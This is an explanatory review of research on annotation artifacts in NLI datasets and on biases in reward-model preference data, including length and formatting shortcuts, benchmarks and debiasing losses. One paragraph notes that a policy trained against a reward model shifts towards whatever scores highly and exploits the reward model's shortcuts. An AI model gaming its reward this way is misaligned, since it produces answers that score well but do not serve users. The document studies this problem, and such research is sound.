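# Lessons from debiasing natural language inference datasets for reward modeling

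## What do inference datasets and preference data have in common?

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). From about 2018, researchers found that neural networks could get many answers right in the standard NLI datasets by using surface cues, such as a "not" in the hypothesis. Over the next five years they developed many debiasing methods to stop models from learning those cues. Reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during its training, have since shown similar faults. They tend to give high scores to long or heavily formatted answers whether or not the content is better. How useful the earlier work is for reward models depends on how similar NLI datasets are to preference data.

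### How people made the NLI datasets

The premise "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors" and contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch." It is neutral towards "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", which may or may not be true of the same scene. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) used this example in their instructions to crowd workers for the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), described in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. Each worker read the caption of a photograph, without seeing the photograph, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. About 2,500 workers produced 570,152 sentence pairs, split almost evenly between entailment, neutral and contradiction.

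Photo captions are short, simple sentences about a narrow range of subjects. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) therefore kept the procedure but drew its premises from ten genres, including telephone calls, travel guides, government documents and fiction. The resulting dataset, MultiNLI (often MNLI), has 433,000 pairs. Only five of the genres appear in the training data, so the test data have a "matched" part from those five and a "mismatched" part from the others.

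In both corpora, workers were given a label, such as contradiction, and then had to write a sentence that fit it.

### How people make preference data

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of two responses an annotator might have to compare. For a prompt about the health benefits of regular exercise, both responses name better heart health, stronger bones and improved mood, one in a plain sentence and the other in a numbered list.

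In preference data, the text exists before the label, which reverses the order in NLI. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes the standard procedure. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine model-written responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so nine responses give 36. Other datasets don't use hired annotators. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), for example, takes pairs of Reddit comments and treats the one with more upvotes as chosen.

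A reward model learns from such pairs to assign a number r(x, y) to a response y to a prompt x. The usual link between scores and choices, as Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, set it out, is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r(x, y+) − r(x, y−))

Here y+ is the chosen response, y− is the rejected one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of three points gives 0.95. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of this probability over all pairs, which raises the scores of chosen responses relative to rejected ones.

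The language model that will answer users, called the policy, then responds to prompts, and developers use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty usually keeps the policy close to the model it started from.

### Artifacts and shortcuts

People who write many sentences on request fall into habits. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) illustrate this with a premise about a woman who sells bamboo sticks and talks to two men on a loading dock. The worker made the description vaguer for entailment ("at least three people"), added a purpose for neutral (to help provide for her family), and added a "not" for contradiction. Across SNLI, words such as "nobody" and "no" pointed to contradiction, and half of all hypotheses with twelve or more tokens were neutral. Some of these habits may come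 from the instructions, whose example about two dogs also changes "dogs" to "animals" and adds a purpose ("to catch a stick").

Such a pattern is called an annotation artifact. It comes from how the dataset was made, and it lets a model predict the label without solving the task. A classifier that saw only the hypothesis could label about 67% of SNLI correctly. Gururangan and colleagues point out that the problem is in the distribution, where too many contradictions look alike. The pattern doesn't make any individual pair wrong.

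A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a pattern of this kind and fails where the pattern no longer holds. In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes changed corners, because it had learned position and ignored shape. Its in-distribution accuracy, meaning accuracy on held-out data collected in the same way as the training data, did not reveal the shortcut because classifying by position and classifying by shape score equally well on such data.

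Preference data also have artifacts, but these come from annotators' choices between responses rather than from text the annotators wrote. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from a collection used to train many open reward models. When only one response in a pair used list formatting, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one used technical jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time.

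*Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) measured both kinds of dataset in the same way. The study trained a mid-sized language model to predict the label from one part of the input, and computed in bits how much that part reduced the model's uncertainty about the label. In SNLI, the words shared by premise and hypothesis supplied 0.289 bits, against 0.969 for the full input. In SHP, the difference in length between the two comments supplied 0.066 bits, against 0.117 for the full text. Length therefore supplied a larger share of the information the model could use in SHP (about 56%) than word overlap did in SNLI (about 30%). Even with the full text, the model could predict far less about which comment people preferred than about which inference was valid.

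### Tests on which the shortcut fails

To expose a shortcut, researchers build a challenge set, a test set on which a known shortcut gives wrong answers. The best-known one for NLI is HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) introduced in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. It targets three rules that a model might pick up from MultiNLI:

- Lexical overlap: a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. The rule wrongly takes "The doctor was paid by the actor" to entail "The doctor paid the actor."
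- Subsequence: a premise entails any unbroken stretch of its words. The rule wrongly takes "The doctor near the actor danced" to entail "The actor danced."
- Constituent: a premise entails any complete phrase in its parse tree. The rule wrongly takes "If the artist slept, the actor ran" to entail "The artist slept."

These rules usually give the right label on training data. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 examples in the MultiNLI training set that support the overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. About half of the 261 have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis, so a model could label them correctly with a second crude rule.

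For each rule, the team wrote ten sentence templates, five where the rule gives the right answer and five where it does not, and generated 1,000 examples from each template. They merged "neutral" and "contradiction" into one label, "non-entailment", because the two were often hard to tell apart in these sentences. They also restricted the vocabulary so that no sentence was implausible in itself; otherwise a model could have rejected "The book read the student" on general knowledge. They tested four models, the newest of which was BERT. All scored well on MultiNLI and nearly always answered "entailment" on HANS. When that answer was wrong, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, compared with 50% for chance. These results are for 2019 models, but the design is still useful because a score near zero is much stronger evidence that a model uses a particular rule than a score that is merely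 low.

Gururangan and colleagues built the "hard" subsets of SNLI and MultiNLI by running their hypothesis-only classifier over the test sets and keeping the examples it got wrong. They called the rest "easy". The best of three NLI models from that time scored 86.5% on the whole SNLI test set and 72.7% on the hard subset. An advantage over HANS, which generates its sentences from templates, is that people wrote the sentences in these subsets. However, "hard" means only that one weak classifier failed, so a low score does not identify the rule that caused it.

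*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a close counterpart to HANS for reward models. It contains a correct and an incorrect response to each of about 1,300 prompts, with each response written in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. "Hard" accuracy is measured on the three in which the incorrect response has the more elaborate style. In October 2024, one of the leading reward models scored 46.6% on these, slightly below chance. The weakness has persisted. Verhoeven and colleagues trained reward models on two human preference datasets in 2026 and found that the models still relied too heavily on length, and on whether a response complied with the request, when judging unfamiliar pairs.

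*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports a rough equivalent of the hypothesis-only classifier. Deleting the question from the input of reward models for mathematics changed their scores little. When one such model picked the best of 16 solutions, average accuracy over four benchmarks was 66.5% with the question and 66.1% without it. The parallel is loose because these models had learned from solutions marked right or wrong, not from preference pairs, and had seen the questions in training. Worked solutions also tend to restate the problem. Altering the numbers in the question moved the scores more than deleting it did, so the models did use the question when it was there.

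The table sets the two fields side by side.

| Natural language inference | Preference data |
|---|---|
| Premise | Prompt |
| Hypothesis | Response |
| Negation words as a cue | Length or formatting as a cue |
| Hypothesis-only model | Response-only model |
| HANS | Style-controlled reward benchmarks |

### Where the parallel breaks down

An NLI label is close to a fact, although it depends on conventions. For example, "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences describe the same event. Bowman and colleagues used photo captions partly to settle such questions in advance. Once a convention is set, people mostly agree. When four more workers labeled a sample of SNLI, at least three of the five labels matched in 98% of cases. Agreement corrected for chance (kappa, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what guessing would give) was 0.70.

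A preference label is an opinion. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) report kappas of 0.27 and 0.39, on a slightly different version of the measure, for two preference datasets with several annotators per pair. In the samples of disagreements they read, verbosity played a part in 38% of cases in one dataset and 44% in the other, while outright errors in a response played a part in 14% and 24%. Most of the dissenters wanted a different kind of answer and had not made a mistake. Discussion can reduce disagreement. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the researchers agreed with one another on 65% to 80% of summary comparisons, depending on difficulty, and on about 95% of those they had discussed.

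People do not always agree with themselves either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and favoured the same response in 68% of them. The sample is tiny, but the result fits the argument in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) that some annotators have no settled preference and form one on the spot. In that paper's data, leaving out the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choices between a clearly good and a clearly bad response are probably stable.

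It is harder to say what counts as an artifact in preference data. In inference data, the word "nobody" does not make a sentence a contradiction, so a model that treats it as proof is wrong. But some people do prefer longer answers, so a reward model that favors length may have learned something true about them. It is also hard to say which preference labels are mistakes. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 1.4% of labels are noisy in one public preference dataset and 47.8% in SHP. Because the SHP figure is so close to half, it seems more likely that upvotes measure something other than quality than that so many labels are errors.

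The training signal also differs. An NLI classifier gets a label for each example, while a reward model learns from comparisons between two responses. Annotators don't score individual responses, and adding the same amount to both scores in the Bradley–Terry formula doesn't change the result, so only differences between the two responses matter. A reward model can learn to favor the longer response in a pair, but it learns nothing about length from two equally long responses. The shortcuts it can learn therefore depend on how the dataset pairs responses. In one of the datasets that Verhoeven and colleagues studied, 21 different language models had written the responses, and the reward models learned which model's style tended to win.

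Finally, an NLI classifier has no influence on the sentences it is given, whereas developers train a policy against the reward model, and the policy's responses shift towards whatever scores highly. A shortcut that barely lowers accuracy on a fixed test set can therefore matter a great deal, because training rewards the policy for finding the cases where the shortcut fails.

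## How are annotation artifacts detected?

The most common test for annotation artifacts is to hide part of the input and check whether a model can still predict the label. This is called a partial-input baseline, or a hypothesis-only baseline when the premise is hidden. For NLI, researchers delete the premises from the training and test sets, train a new classifier on the hypotheses alone, and compare its accuracy with that of always guessing the most common label. Nobody can tell whether "The boy is crying" follows from a premise without reading the premise, so if the classifier does much better than guessing, the hypotheses probably contain cues to the labels.

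### Hypothesis-only classifiers

Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, a simple off-the-shelf classifier that treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and two-word phrases, to predict labels from the hypotheses alone. It labeled 67% of SNLI correctly, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI, it reached about 53%, compared with 35% for guessing.

To find out which words gave the labels away, the team computed the pointwise mutual information between each word and each label:

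PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

The value is zero when a word occurs with a label as often as chance would predict, and positive when it occurs more often. Generic words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors" were associated with entailment, and modifiers such as "tall" and "sad" with neutral. "Sleeping" was associated with contradiction because it rules out almost any activity in a photograph, and so was "cat", probably because many of the photographs showed dogs. Even the most informative words were not very frequent, so the classifier must have combined many small cues.

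Hypothesis length was another cue to the label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI had nine tokens, while 60% of the entailed ones had seven or fewer. Workers seem to have written some entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise, since 8.8% of all entailed hypotheses used only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the neutral and contradictory ones.

Around the same time, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets with a neural classifier in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018). The table gives the classifier's accuracy in percent.

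| Dataset | Source of the examples | Hypothesis only | Commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Workers wrote hypotheses | 69.0 | 34.3 |
| MultiNLI (matched, development set) | Workers wrote hypotheses | 55.5 | 35.5 |
| SciTail | People judged existing pairs | 66.6 | 60.0 |
| JOCI | People judged existing pairs | 62.6 | 57.3 |
| ADD-1 | People judged existing pairs | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| SICK | People judged existing pairs | 56.9 | 56.9 |
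| MPE | People judged existing pairs | 42.4 | 42.4 |
| SPR | Automatic conversion from another task | 86.6 | 65.4 |
| FN+ | Automatic conversion from another task | 61.1 | 57.5 |
| DPR | Automatic conversion from another task | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The classifier did better than always guessing the most common label on six of the ten datasets. On SPR, where a typical hypothesis is "The judge was aware of the dismissing", it also beat the best published model that used the premises, which scored 80.6%. It did no better than guessing on ADD-1, SICK, MPE and DPR. These are the four smallest datasets, with about 10,000 examples or fewer each, so the classifier may have had too little training data.

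Preference data most resembles the datasets in which people judged existing text, and there the gains were modest, at most 6.5 points. But text that nobody wrote to fit a label can still have artifacts. A program made FN+ by replacing words in sentences with supposed paraphrases, and the bad replacements often broke the grammar, as in "That is the way the system creations." In samples of the classifier's correct answers, Poliak and colleagues found that 88% of the hypotheses labeled entailed were grammatical, compared with 20% of those labeled not entailed. The classifier had probably learned to associate bad grammar with non-entailment.

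### The same test in question answering

In the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), a system answers a question by selecting part of a passage. Jia and Liang (2017) added simple distracting sentences to the passages without changing the questions. Gururangan and colleagues report that the accuracy of the leading systems then fell drastically, which suggests that those systems had been matching surface features of the question to the passage.

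Kaushik and Lipton (2018) instead hid part of the input, training some models on the questions alone and others on the passages alone. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey, reports that these models outscored the best full-input systems of the time on several reading datasets. SQuAD looked sound under this test, even though distracting sentences had badly hurt models' performance on it.

The task from this period most similar to comparing a preference pair is Story Cloze, in which a system reads a four-sentence story and chooses between two endings. In 2017, Schwartz and colleagues set a new record on it with a linear classifier that used only the writing style of the endings, not the story. Choosing between two responses to a prompt has the same form, so a reward model could in principle rely on the style of the responses and ignore the prompt.

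### What the test leaves open

A partial-input model can find only the cues in the part of the input it sees. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) shows this with an altered version of SNLI that has one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis. When the premise contains code word A, the label is entailment if the hypothesis contains B, neutral if it contains D and contradiction if it contains F. The other combinations are arranged so that each code word occurs with all three labels. A model that sees only one sentence therefore learns nothing from its code word, but a model that reads both can get every label right without understanding either sentence.

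Feng and colleagues then looked for something similar in the real SNLI. Their hypothesis-only classifier, based on BERT, scored 70.1%. When they added the last noun of the premise, the score rose to 74.6%, so the extra word let the classifier solve 15% of the examples it had missed. For example, adding "camera" changed its prediction for "The young boy is crying" from entailment to contradiction. In the training captions, children facing a camera tended to be smiling. A person would not say that "camera" contradicts "The young boy is crying", so this is an artifact, and a hypothesis-only test cannot find it.

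A good score shows that a cue exists in the data, but a model that sees the whole input may not depend on it. To test this, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, took SNLI examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple bag-of-words model had labeled correctly, and rewrote the premise so that the right label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicted the original premise, in which she was walking the ox in a green field. The new premise had her riding it across the Sahara. A model that used only the hypothesis would keep its old answer and be wrong.

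RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, usually predicted the correct label for the new premise. It scored between 76% and 90% on five of the six kinds of label change, but only 42% on the change from neutral to entailment. Entailment requires the premise to support every detail of the hypothesis, so the low score leaves some doubt about how well the model used the details of the premise. On a related task, in which an extra sentence makes the hypothesis more or less likely, it scored 75% to 76%. RoBERTa was still clearly doing more than a hypothesis-only model could, although such a model had scored 70% on the original test set.

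*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) reports a more mixed result from a cruder edit that needs no human writer, replacing the premise with one from a random other example. The new premise and the hypothesis are almost always unrelated, so the right label is neutral, and the paper counts how often a model that had answered "entailment" or "contradiction" changed its answer. On MultiNLI, fine-tuned models did so in 47% to 82% of cases. On SQuAD 2.0, which includes questions with no answer, they changed their answer at least 97% of the time, even though question-only models do very well on that dataset. Strong cues in the data therefore poorly predicted how the full-input models behaved.

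The two studies conflict less than they appear to. They used different datasets, because random premises in SNLI often describe the same kind of scene as the hypothesis, and Elazar and colleagues found that the neutral label was right for only 70% of such pairs. Their models had also seen few unrelated sentence pairs in training. When they added such pairs to the training data of one MultiNLI model, the share of changed answers rose from 71.5% to 99.7% without reducing ordinary accuracy. The model could evidently use the premise, but had not learned from ordinary training how to handle an irrelevant one.

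Researchers still use partial-input tests, and the same caution applies. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), which studies automated judges of AI agents' mistakes, adds a direct check by moving one suspected cue within a record, leaving the mistake in place, and testing whether the judge's answer moves too.

### When language models write the examples

Crowd workers take mental shortcuts because they are in a hurry. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2024) found that language models write less varied sentences than crowd workers do. Proebsting and Poliak gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B the original SNLI instructions and a third of the SNLI training premises. They checked 300 pairs from each model by hand and dropped a fourth model, PaLM 2, because too many of its labels were wrong.

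A hypothesis-only classifier based on BERT scored 72% on the human-written data, 86% on Mistral's hypotheses, 91% on Llama's and 96% on GPT-4's. GPT-4's labels were the most accurate of the four models', so accurate labels did not prevent artifacts. The phrase "swimming in a pool" appeared in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions, or over a fifth of them. Some of the give-away words came from the instructions, such as "couch", which appeared in the example about pets and became a sign of contradiction in Mistral's data.

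A classifier trained on human-written hypotheses scored 88% on hypotheses written by GPT-4, higher than its score on human-written ones. GPT-4's hypotheses apparently contained much the same patterns as the crowd workers', but more consistently.

These models were from 2023, and newer ones may write with more variety. The finding matters for reward modeling because language models write the responses in most preference data. Usually nobody tells them which response is supposed to lose, which removes the main cause of the problem in SNLI. But a developer who makes synthetic pairs by asking a model for one good answer and one deliberately bad one is repeating the SNLI procedure, so the bad answers will probably have a recognizable style.

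### What reward models memorize

Verhoeven and colleagues took a different route to artifacts in preference data. They did not hide part of the input. They hid whole examples and compared how a reward model handled a preference pair when it had trained on the pair and when it had not. The difference is called counterfactual memorization:

memorization = average P(chosen beats rejected) when the pair is in the training data − average P(chosen beats rejected) when it is held out

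If reward models give the chosen response a probability of 0.9 when trained on a pair and 0.3 when trained without it, the pair's memorization score is 0.6. A score near zero means that training on the pair made little difference, either because the models could predict the answer from other pairs or because they never learned it.

These averages require many training runs, so for each of two datasets, the team trained 25 reward models, each on a different subset, with every pair present in 20 subsets and absent from five. They split the data by user so that no model could learn a person's tastes from one conversation and apply them to a held-out one. The first dataset, PRISM, has about 58,000 pairs, with responses from 21 language models, each scored from 1 to 100. The second, which the paper calls COMMUNITY, has 137,000 pairs from users in India and the United States, with all responses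 written by a single language model. The team then used 84 measured features of each response, and information about users and conversations, to predict which pairs the reward models had memorized.

Training helped most on easy pairs, where people clearly preferred one response, and this was the strongest general pattern. The reverse would be better, with general rules covering the easy pairs and memory reserved for the subtle ones. In PRISM, the training objective partly explains the pattern because it took the size of each user's preference into account. COMMUNITY provides better evidence because the researchers had to estimate the margin from other users' ratings, and the reward models never received it directly.

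In PRISM, memorization was most closely tied to which language model had written each response. The reward models did badly on unseen pairs whenever a less popular model had given the better answer, and they got such pairs right only after training on them. They also had to memorize the pairs in which the longer or more compliant response lost.

A memorization score does not measure a shortcut directly. A shortcut that works throughout a dataset also works on held-out pairs from that dataset, so it looks like successful generalization. Exceptions to the shortcut are the pairs that get high memorization scores.

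COMMUNITY has only one response model, so it could not show an effect of model identity. Memorization was instead high for users who had at most finished secondary school. These users did not differ from others in English proficiency or in the topics they discussed, but nearly all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment aimed at people with less education. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models had learned an artifact of how the dataset was put together. That is plausible, but education and recruitment wave overlap so closely that the data can hardly separate their effects.

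The reward models were fine-tuned from a small pretrained model with one billion parameters. The team repeated a reduced version of the experiment with a three-billion-parameter model. The memorization scores of the two sizes correlated strongly, and in PRISM the same groups of features mattered most. This is only limited reassurance about scale, as many reward models are several times larger. The researchers trained for three passes through the data although accuracy on held-out pairs peaked after one, so the amount of memorization is probably higher than in normal use. The links between features and memorization are only correlations, as the study did not change a response's style to see whether the score changed.

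Some of a reward model's preference for particular writers may not come from preference data. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models slightly favor text from the language model they were built on, even after accounting for the training data. Tests of a preference dataset cannot detect this bias because it comes from the underlying language model.

### Reward models without the prompt

The direct counterpart of a hypothesis-only classifier would be a reward model trained on pairs of responses without their prompts. Random guessing would be 50% accurate. Most of the evidence comes from a weaker test, which deletes or replaces the prompts given to a reward model that has already been trained.

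Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* that the usual training loss does little to make a reward model use the prompt. A given pair of responses normally appears under only one prompt, so widening the gap between their scores lowers the loss whether or not that gap depends on the prompt. Mao and colleagues used QRM-Llama3-8B, a strong open reward model, to rescore pairs from two of its training datasets with randomly drawn prompts. The score gaps between chosen and rejected responses stayed centered on their original values.

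They then split the reward into two parts:

r(x, y) = r₁(x, y) + r₂(y)

Here r₂ is the prompt-free reward, which depends only on the response, and r₁ is whatever the prompt adds. To find the prompt-free gap between two responses, they look for the number g that satisfies

average over prompts of σ(gap under that prompt − g) = 1/2

Once g is subtracted, the model should have no overall preference between the two responses. Suppose that three equally likely prompts give gaps of 3, 2 and 1. Then g is 2, and only the remaining 1 point of the first gap depends on the prompt. The real calculation gives more weight to prompts that could plausibly have led to these two responses.

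In one of their experiments, they took pairs from SHP, the Reddit dataset, and added altered copies in which the prompt also asked for the shortest or longest possible answer. In each copy, the originally rejected comment met that request and became the chosen one. A model that took the request into account could learn from both versions. But the reward model they trained in the ordinary way, with a one-billion-parameter backbone, largely learned to prefer the originally rejected comments. It averaged 46.4% on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, against 52.0% for a model trained on the original pairs alone.

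The swapped-prompt result for QRM-Llama3-8B is harder to interpret because a preference pair has no neutral label. When Elazar and colleagues swapped a premise, the right answer became "neutral", so a model that kept its old answer was wrong. But if the new prompt asks for a pasta recipe and both responses are about tax law, neither is useful, and keeping the old ranking is not obviously a mistake.

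The reward model may even have penalized both responses for being irrelevant. A wrong prompt could lower both scores by five points without changing the gap between them, so the penalty would be visible only in the scores themselves. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measured how far a response's score dropped under a wrong prompt.

Deleting a prompt can also give very different results from replacing it. Deleting the question barely affected the mathematical reward models that Xu and colleagues tested, but shuffling questions between problems lowered average accuracy for one set of solutions to 24.0%, below the study's baseline of 24.8%. Only a wrong question conflicts with the solution. A model trained with prompts has also received few inputs without them, so its behavior on such inputs may be poor evidence of how it normally works. Training a separate response-only model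 avoids that difficulty, but shows only what is in the data.

### Why a high response-only score proves less

In SNLI, workers wrote one entailed, one neutral and one contradictory hypothesis for every premise. A hypothesis-only classifier would therefore score about a third if the hypotheses contained no clues to the label, so a score of 67% shows that they do. But a high hypothesis-only score doesn't always indicate an artifact, even in NLI. A hypothesis-only model can tell that "Experts were sentient" is likely to be true and "The campaign was sentient" false, and Poliak and colleagues consider it "not strictly wrong" to use such world knowledge, which helps explain the high score on SPR.

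With preference data, such exceptions are normal. A response that breaks off in the middle of a sentence, contradicts itself or contains an arithmetic error is worse than a sound one under almost any prompt. Suppose 40% of the pairs in a dataset contain a response with such a defect, which annotators always reject, and the other 60% cannot be decided without the prompt. A response-only model would get all of the first group and half of the second right, so its accuracy would be 70% even though the data contain no artifacts. Nobody knows the corresponding figure for a real dataset, so there is no fixed threshold above which a response-only model's accuracy suggests artifacts.

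For the same reason, a large prompt-free reward is not necessarily a fault. Mao and colleagues describe it as a sign of prejudice, which may often be fair when the reward comes from length, but clear writing and correct arithmetic would also increase it. A response-only score is more informative when researchers can identify what produces it, for example by checking how much of it remains among pairs of equal length. Identifying a feature this way does not establish whether it is an error.

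Another option is to build test data in which the correct choice depends on the prompt. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, starts with four responses in different styles and has a language model write a matching prompt for each. For example, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery is matched with a request for a precise legal definition, and a longer, chatty one with a request for an explanation that suits a safety workshop for teenagers. If each response competes with the other three under its own prompt, every pair of responses occurs twice with opposite answers, so a model that ignores prompts scores exactly 50%. However, these prompts ask for a particular style, and many real prompts do not. A reward model could do well on this test and still rely on length when the user hasn't said what kind of answer they want.

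## How do methods for a known bias work?

In 2019, several research groups began using bias-only models, such as hypothesis-only classifiers, to counter artifacts as well as test for them. In these methods, developers first train a weak bias-only model to predict the label from the biased features alone. They then train the main model on the full input, with a loss that depends on the bias-only model's predictions, so that the main model gains little from learning the same shortcut. At test time, they use only the main model.

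Deleting the biased features would often make the task impossible, although it would be simpler. For example, a model shouldn't answer "contradiction" just because a sentence contains "not", but it needs that word to understand the sentence. *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019) argues that the problem is the relation between the feature and the label, which may change outside the dataset, rather than the feature itself.

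A bias-only model can take any form. For word overlap, *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) used a linear classifier with five features, including the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise. One bias-only model from He and colleagues read both sentences but ignored word order, and it labeled 81.2% of SNLI correctly. He and colleagues acknowledge that some of that accuracy must come from real information about meaning. The methods below discount whatever the bias-only model can predict, whether or not it is an artifact.

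In the formulas, b_k is the bias-only model's probability for label k, p_k is the main model's, and y is the correct label. Ordinary training minimizes −log p_y.

### Reweighting

The simplest method gives less weight to examples that the bias-only model gets right:

loss = −(1 − b_y) log p_y

If the bias-only model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the example counts for 0.1 of its normal weight. If the probability is 0.2, it counts for 0.8. This weighting shrinks the example's gradient without changing its direction.

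Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, raise the factor to a power γ and call the result debiased focal loss:

loss = −(1 − b_y)^γ log p_y

Setting γ to 0 gives ordinary training, and setting it to 1 gives the formula above. The team used γ = 2 throughout, which changes the two weights in the example from 0.1 and 0.8 to 0.01 and 0.64. They also trained both models at the same time. Where the two models shared a sentence encoder, the team stopped the bias-only model's loss from updating the encoder, because the main model would otherwise have picked up the biased features through it.

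### Product of experts

Product of experts multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label, rescales the results so that they add up to one, and trains on the combined prediction:

p̂ = softmax(log p + log b), loss = −log p̂_y

Suppose the bias-only model sees a "not" and gives contradiction 0.8 and the other two labels 0.1 each, while the untrained main model gives every label a third. The combined prediction is then the same as the bias-only model's. The gradient with respect to the main model's raw score for label k is

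p̂_k − 1 if k is the correct label, and p̂_k otherwise

Ordinary training uses the same formula with p in place of p̂. If contradiction is correct, the upward push on its score is 0.2, compared with 0.67 in ordinary training. If entailment is correct, the upward push on its score is 0.9. Product of experts therefore strengthens the signal from exceptions to the shortcut, while reweighting only weakens the signal from the other examples. When the bias-only model assigns all its probability to the correct label, the gradient is zero. When it assigns equal probability to every label, the gradient is the same as in ordinary training.

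He et al. arrived at the same method by adding the two models' raw scores. They showed that its loss equals the ordinary loss plus log Σ b_k p_k, apart from a constant. The extra term is large when both models favor the same label, so it penalizes agreement with the bias-only model.

Clark and colleagues justify the product with an assumption of independence. Split the input into biased features and everything else. Bayes' rule gives

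P(label | input) ∝ P(label | rest) × P(biased features | label, rest)

If the biased features and the rest are independent given the label, "rest" drops out of the last factor. A second use of Bayes' rule then gives

P(label | input) ∝ P(label | rest) × P(label | biased features) / P(label)

The bias-only model estimates P(label | biased features), and P(label) has no effect when the labels are balanced. To fit the data, the main model must learn the remaining factor, P(label | rest), which is the unbiased prediction developers want.

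### Learned-mixin

The independence assumption often fails because a cue can be reliable for some inputs and useless for others. Learned-mixin, also from Clark and colleagues, lets the main model decide how far to trust the bias-only model on each input:

p̂ = softmax(log p + g(x) log b)

g(x) is a non-negative function of the main model's last hidden layer. When g(x) is 1, the method is the same as product of experts, and when it is 0, the bias-only model has no effect.

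This freedom creates a loophole. The main model can learn the shortcut itself and set g(x) to zero, which amounts to ordinary training. Clark and colleagues therefore add a penalty on the entropy, or evenness, of the scaled bias prediction:

penalty = w × H(softmax(g(x) log b))

When g(x) is near zero, that prediction is nearly uniform and the penalty is near its highest. In one question-answering experiment, g(x) averaged 0.13 without the penalty and 5.16 with it. The best penalty strength, w, varied from 0.005 to 2 across experiments. It was chosen using the test sets because there was no other data in which the bias changed, so the results with the penalty are somewhat optimistic.

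### Three artificial biases

Clark and colleagues added artificial biases to MultiNLI to see where each method fails. They put a token, "0", "1" or "2", at the start of each hypothesis, each corresponding to one label. The bias-only model received only this token as input. In the main test set the token was random, so a model that relied on it would lose accuracy.

- In Indicator, the token matched the correct label 80% of the time.
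- In Excluder, it matched only 3% of the time, so it usually ruled out one label and left two.
- In Dependent, a second token at the end of the hypothesis showed whether the first could be trusted. In 80% of examples the first token matched the label with a probability of 90%, and in the other 20% it was random. The bias-only model did not see the second token.

The table gives accuracy in percent on the test sets with random tokens. The main model was a recurrent network of a type common before BERT.

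| Training method | Indicator | Excluder | Dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 69.4 | 68.1 | 63.2 |
| Reweighting | 75.4 | 70.4 | 69.8 |
| Product of experts | 76.3 | 77.3 | 71.9 |
| Learned-mixin | 76.3 | 77.8 | 75.8 |
| Learned-mixin with penalty | 76.8 | 77.9 | 75.8 |
| Training on random tokens | 78.9 | 78.9 | 78.9 |

Every method worked on Indicator. Reweighting recovered little on Excluder because the bias-only model gave the correct label a probability of about one half on almost every example. Nearly all the weights were therefore equal, so reweighting had almost no effect on training. Clark and colleagues conclude that reweighting needs at least a few examples without the bias, so that it can give them more weight.

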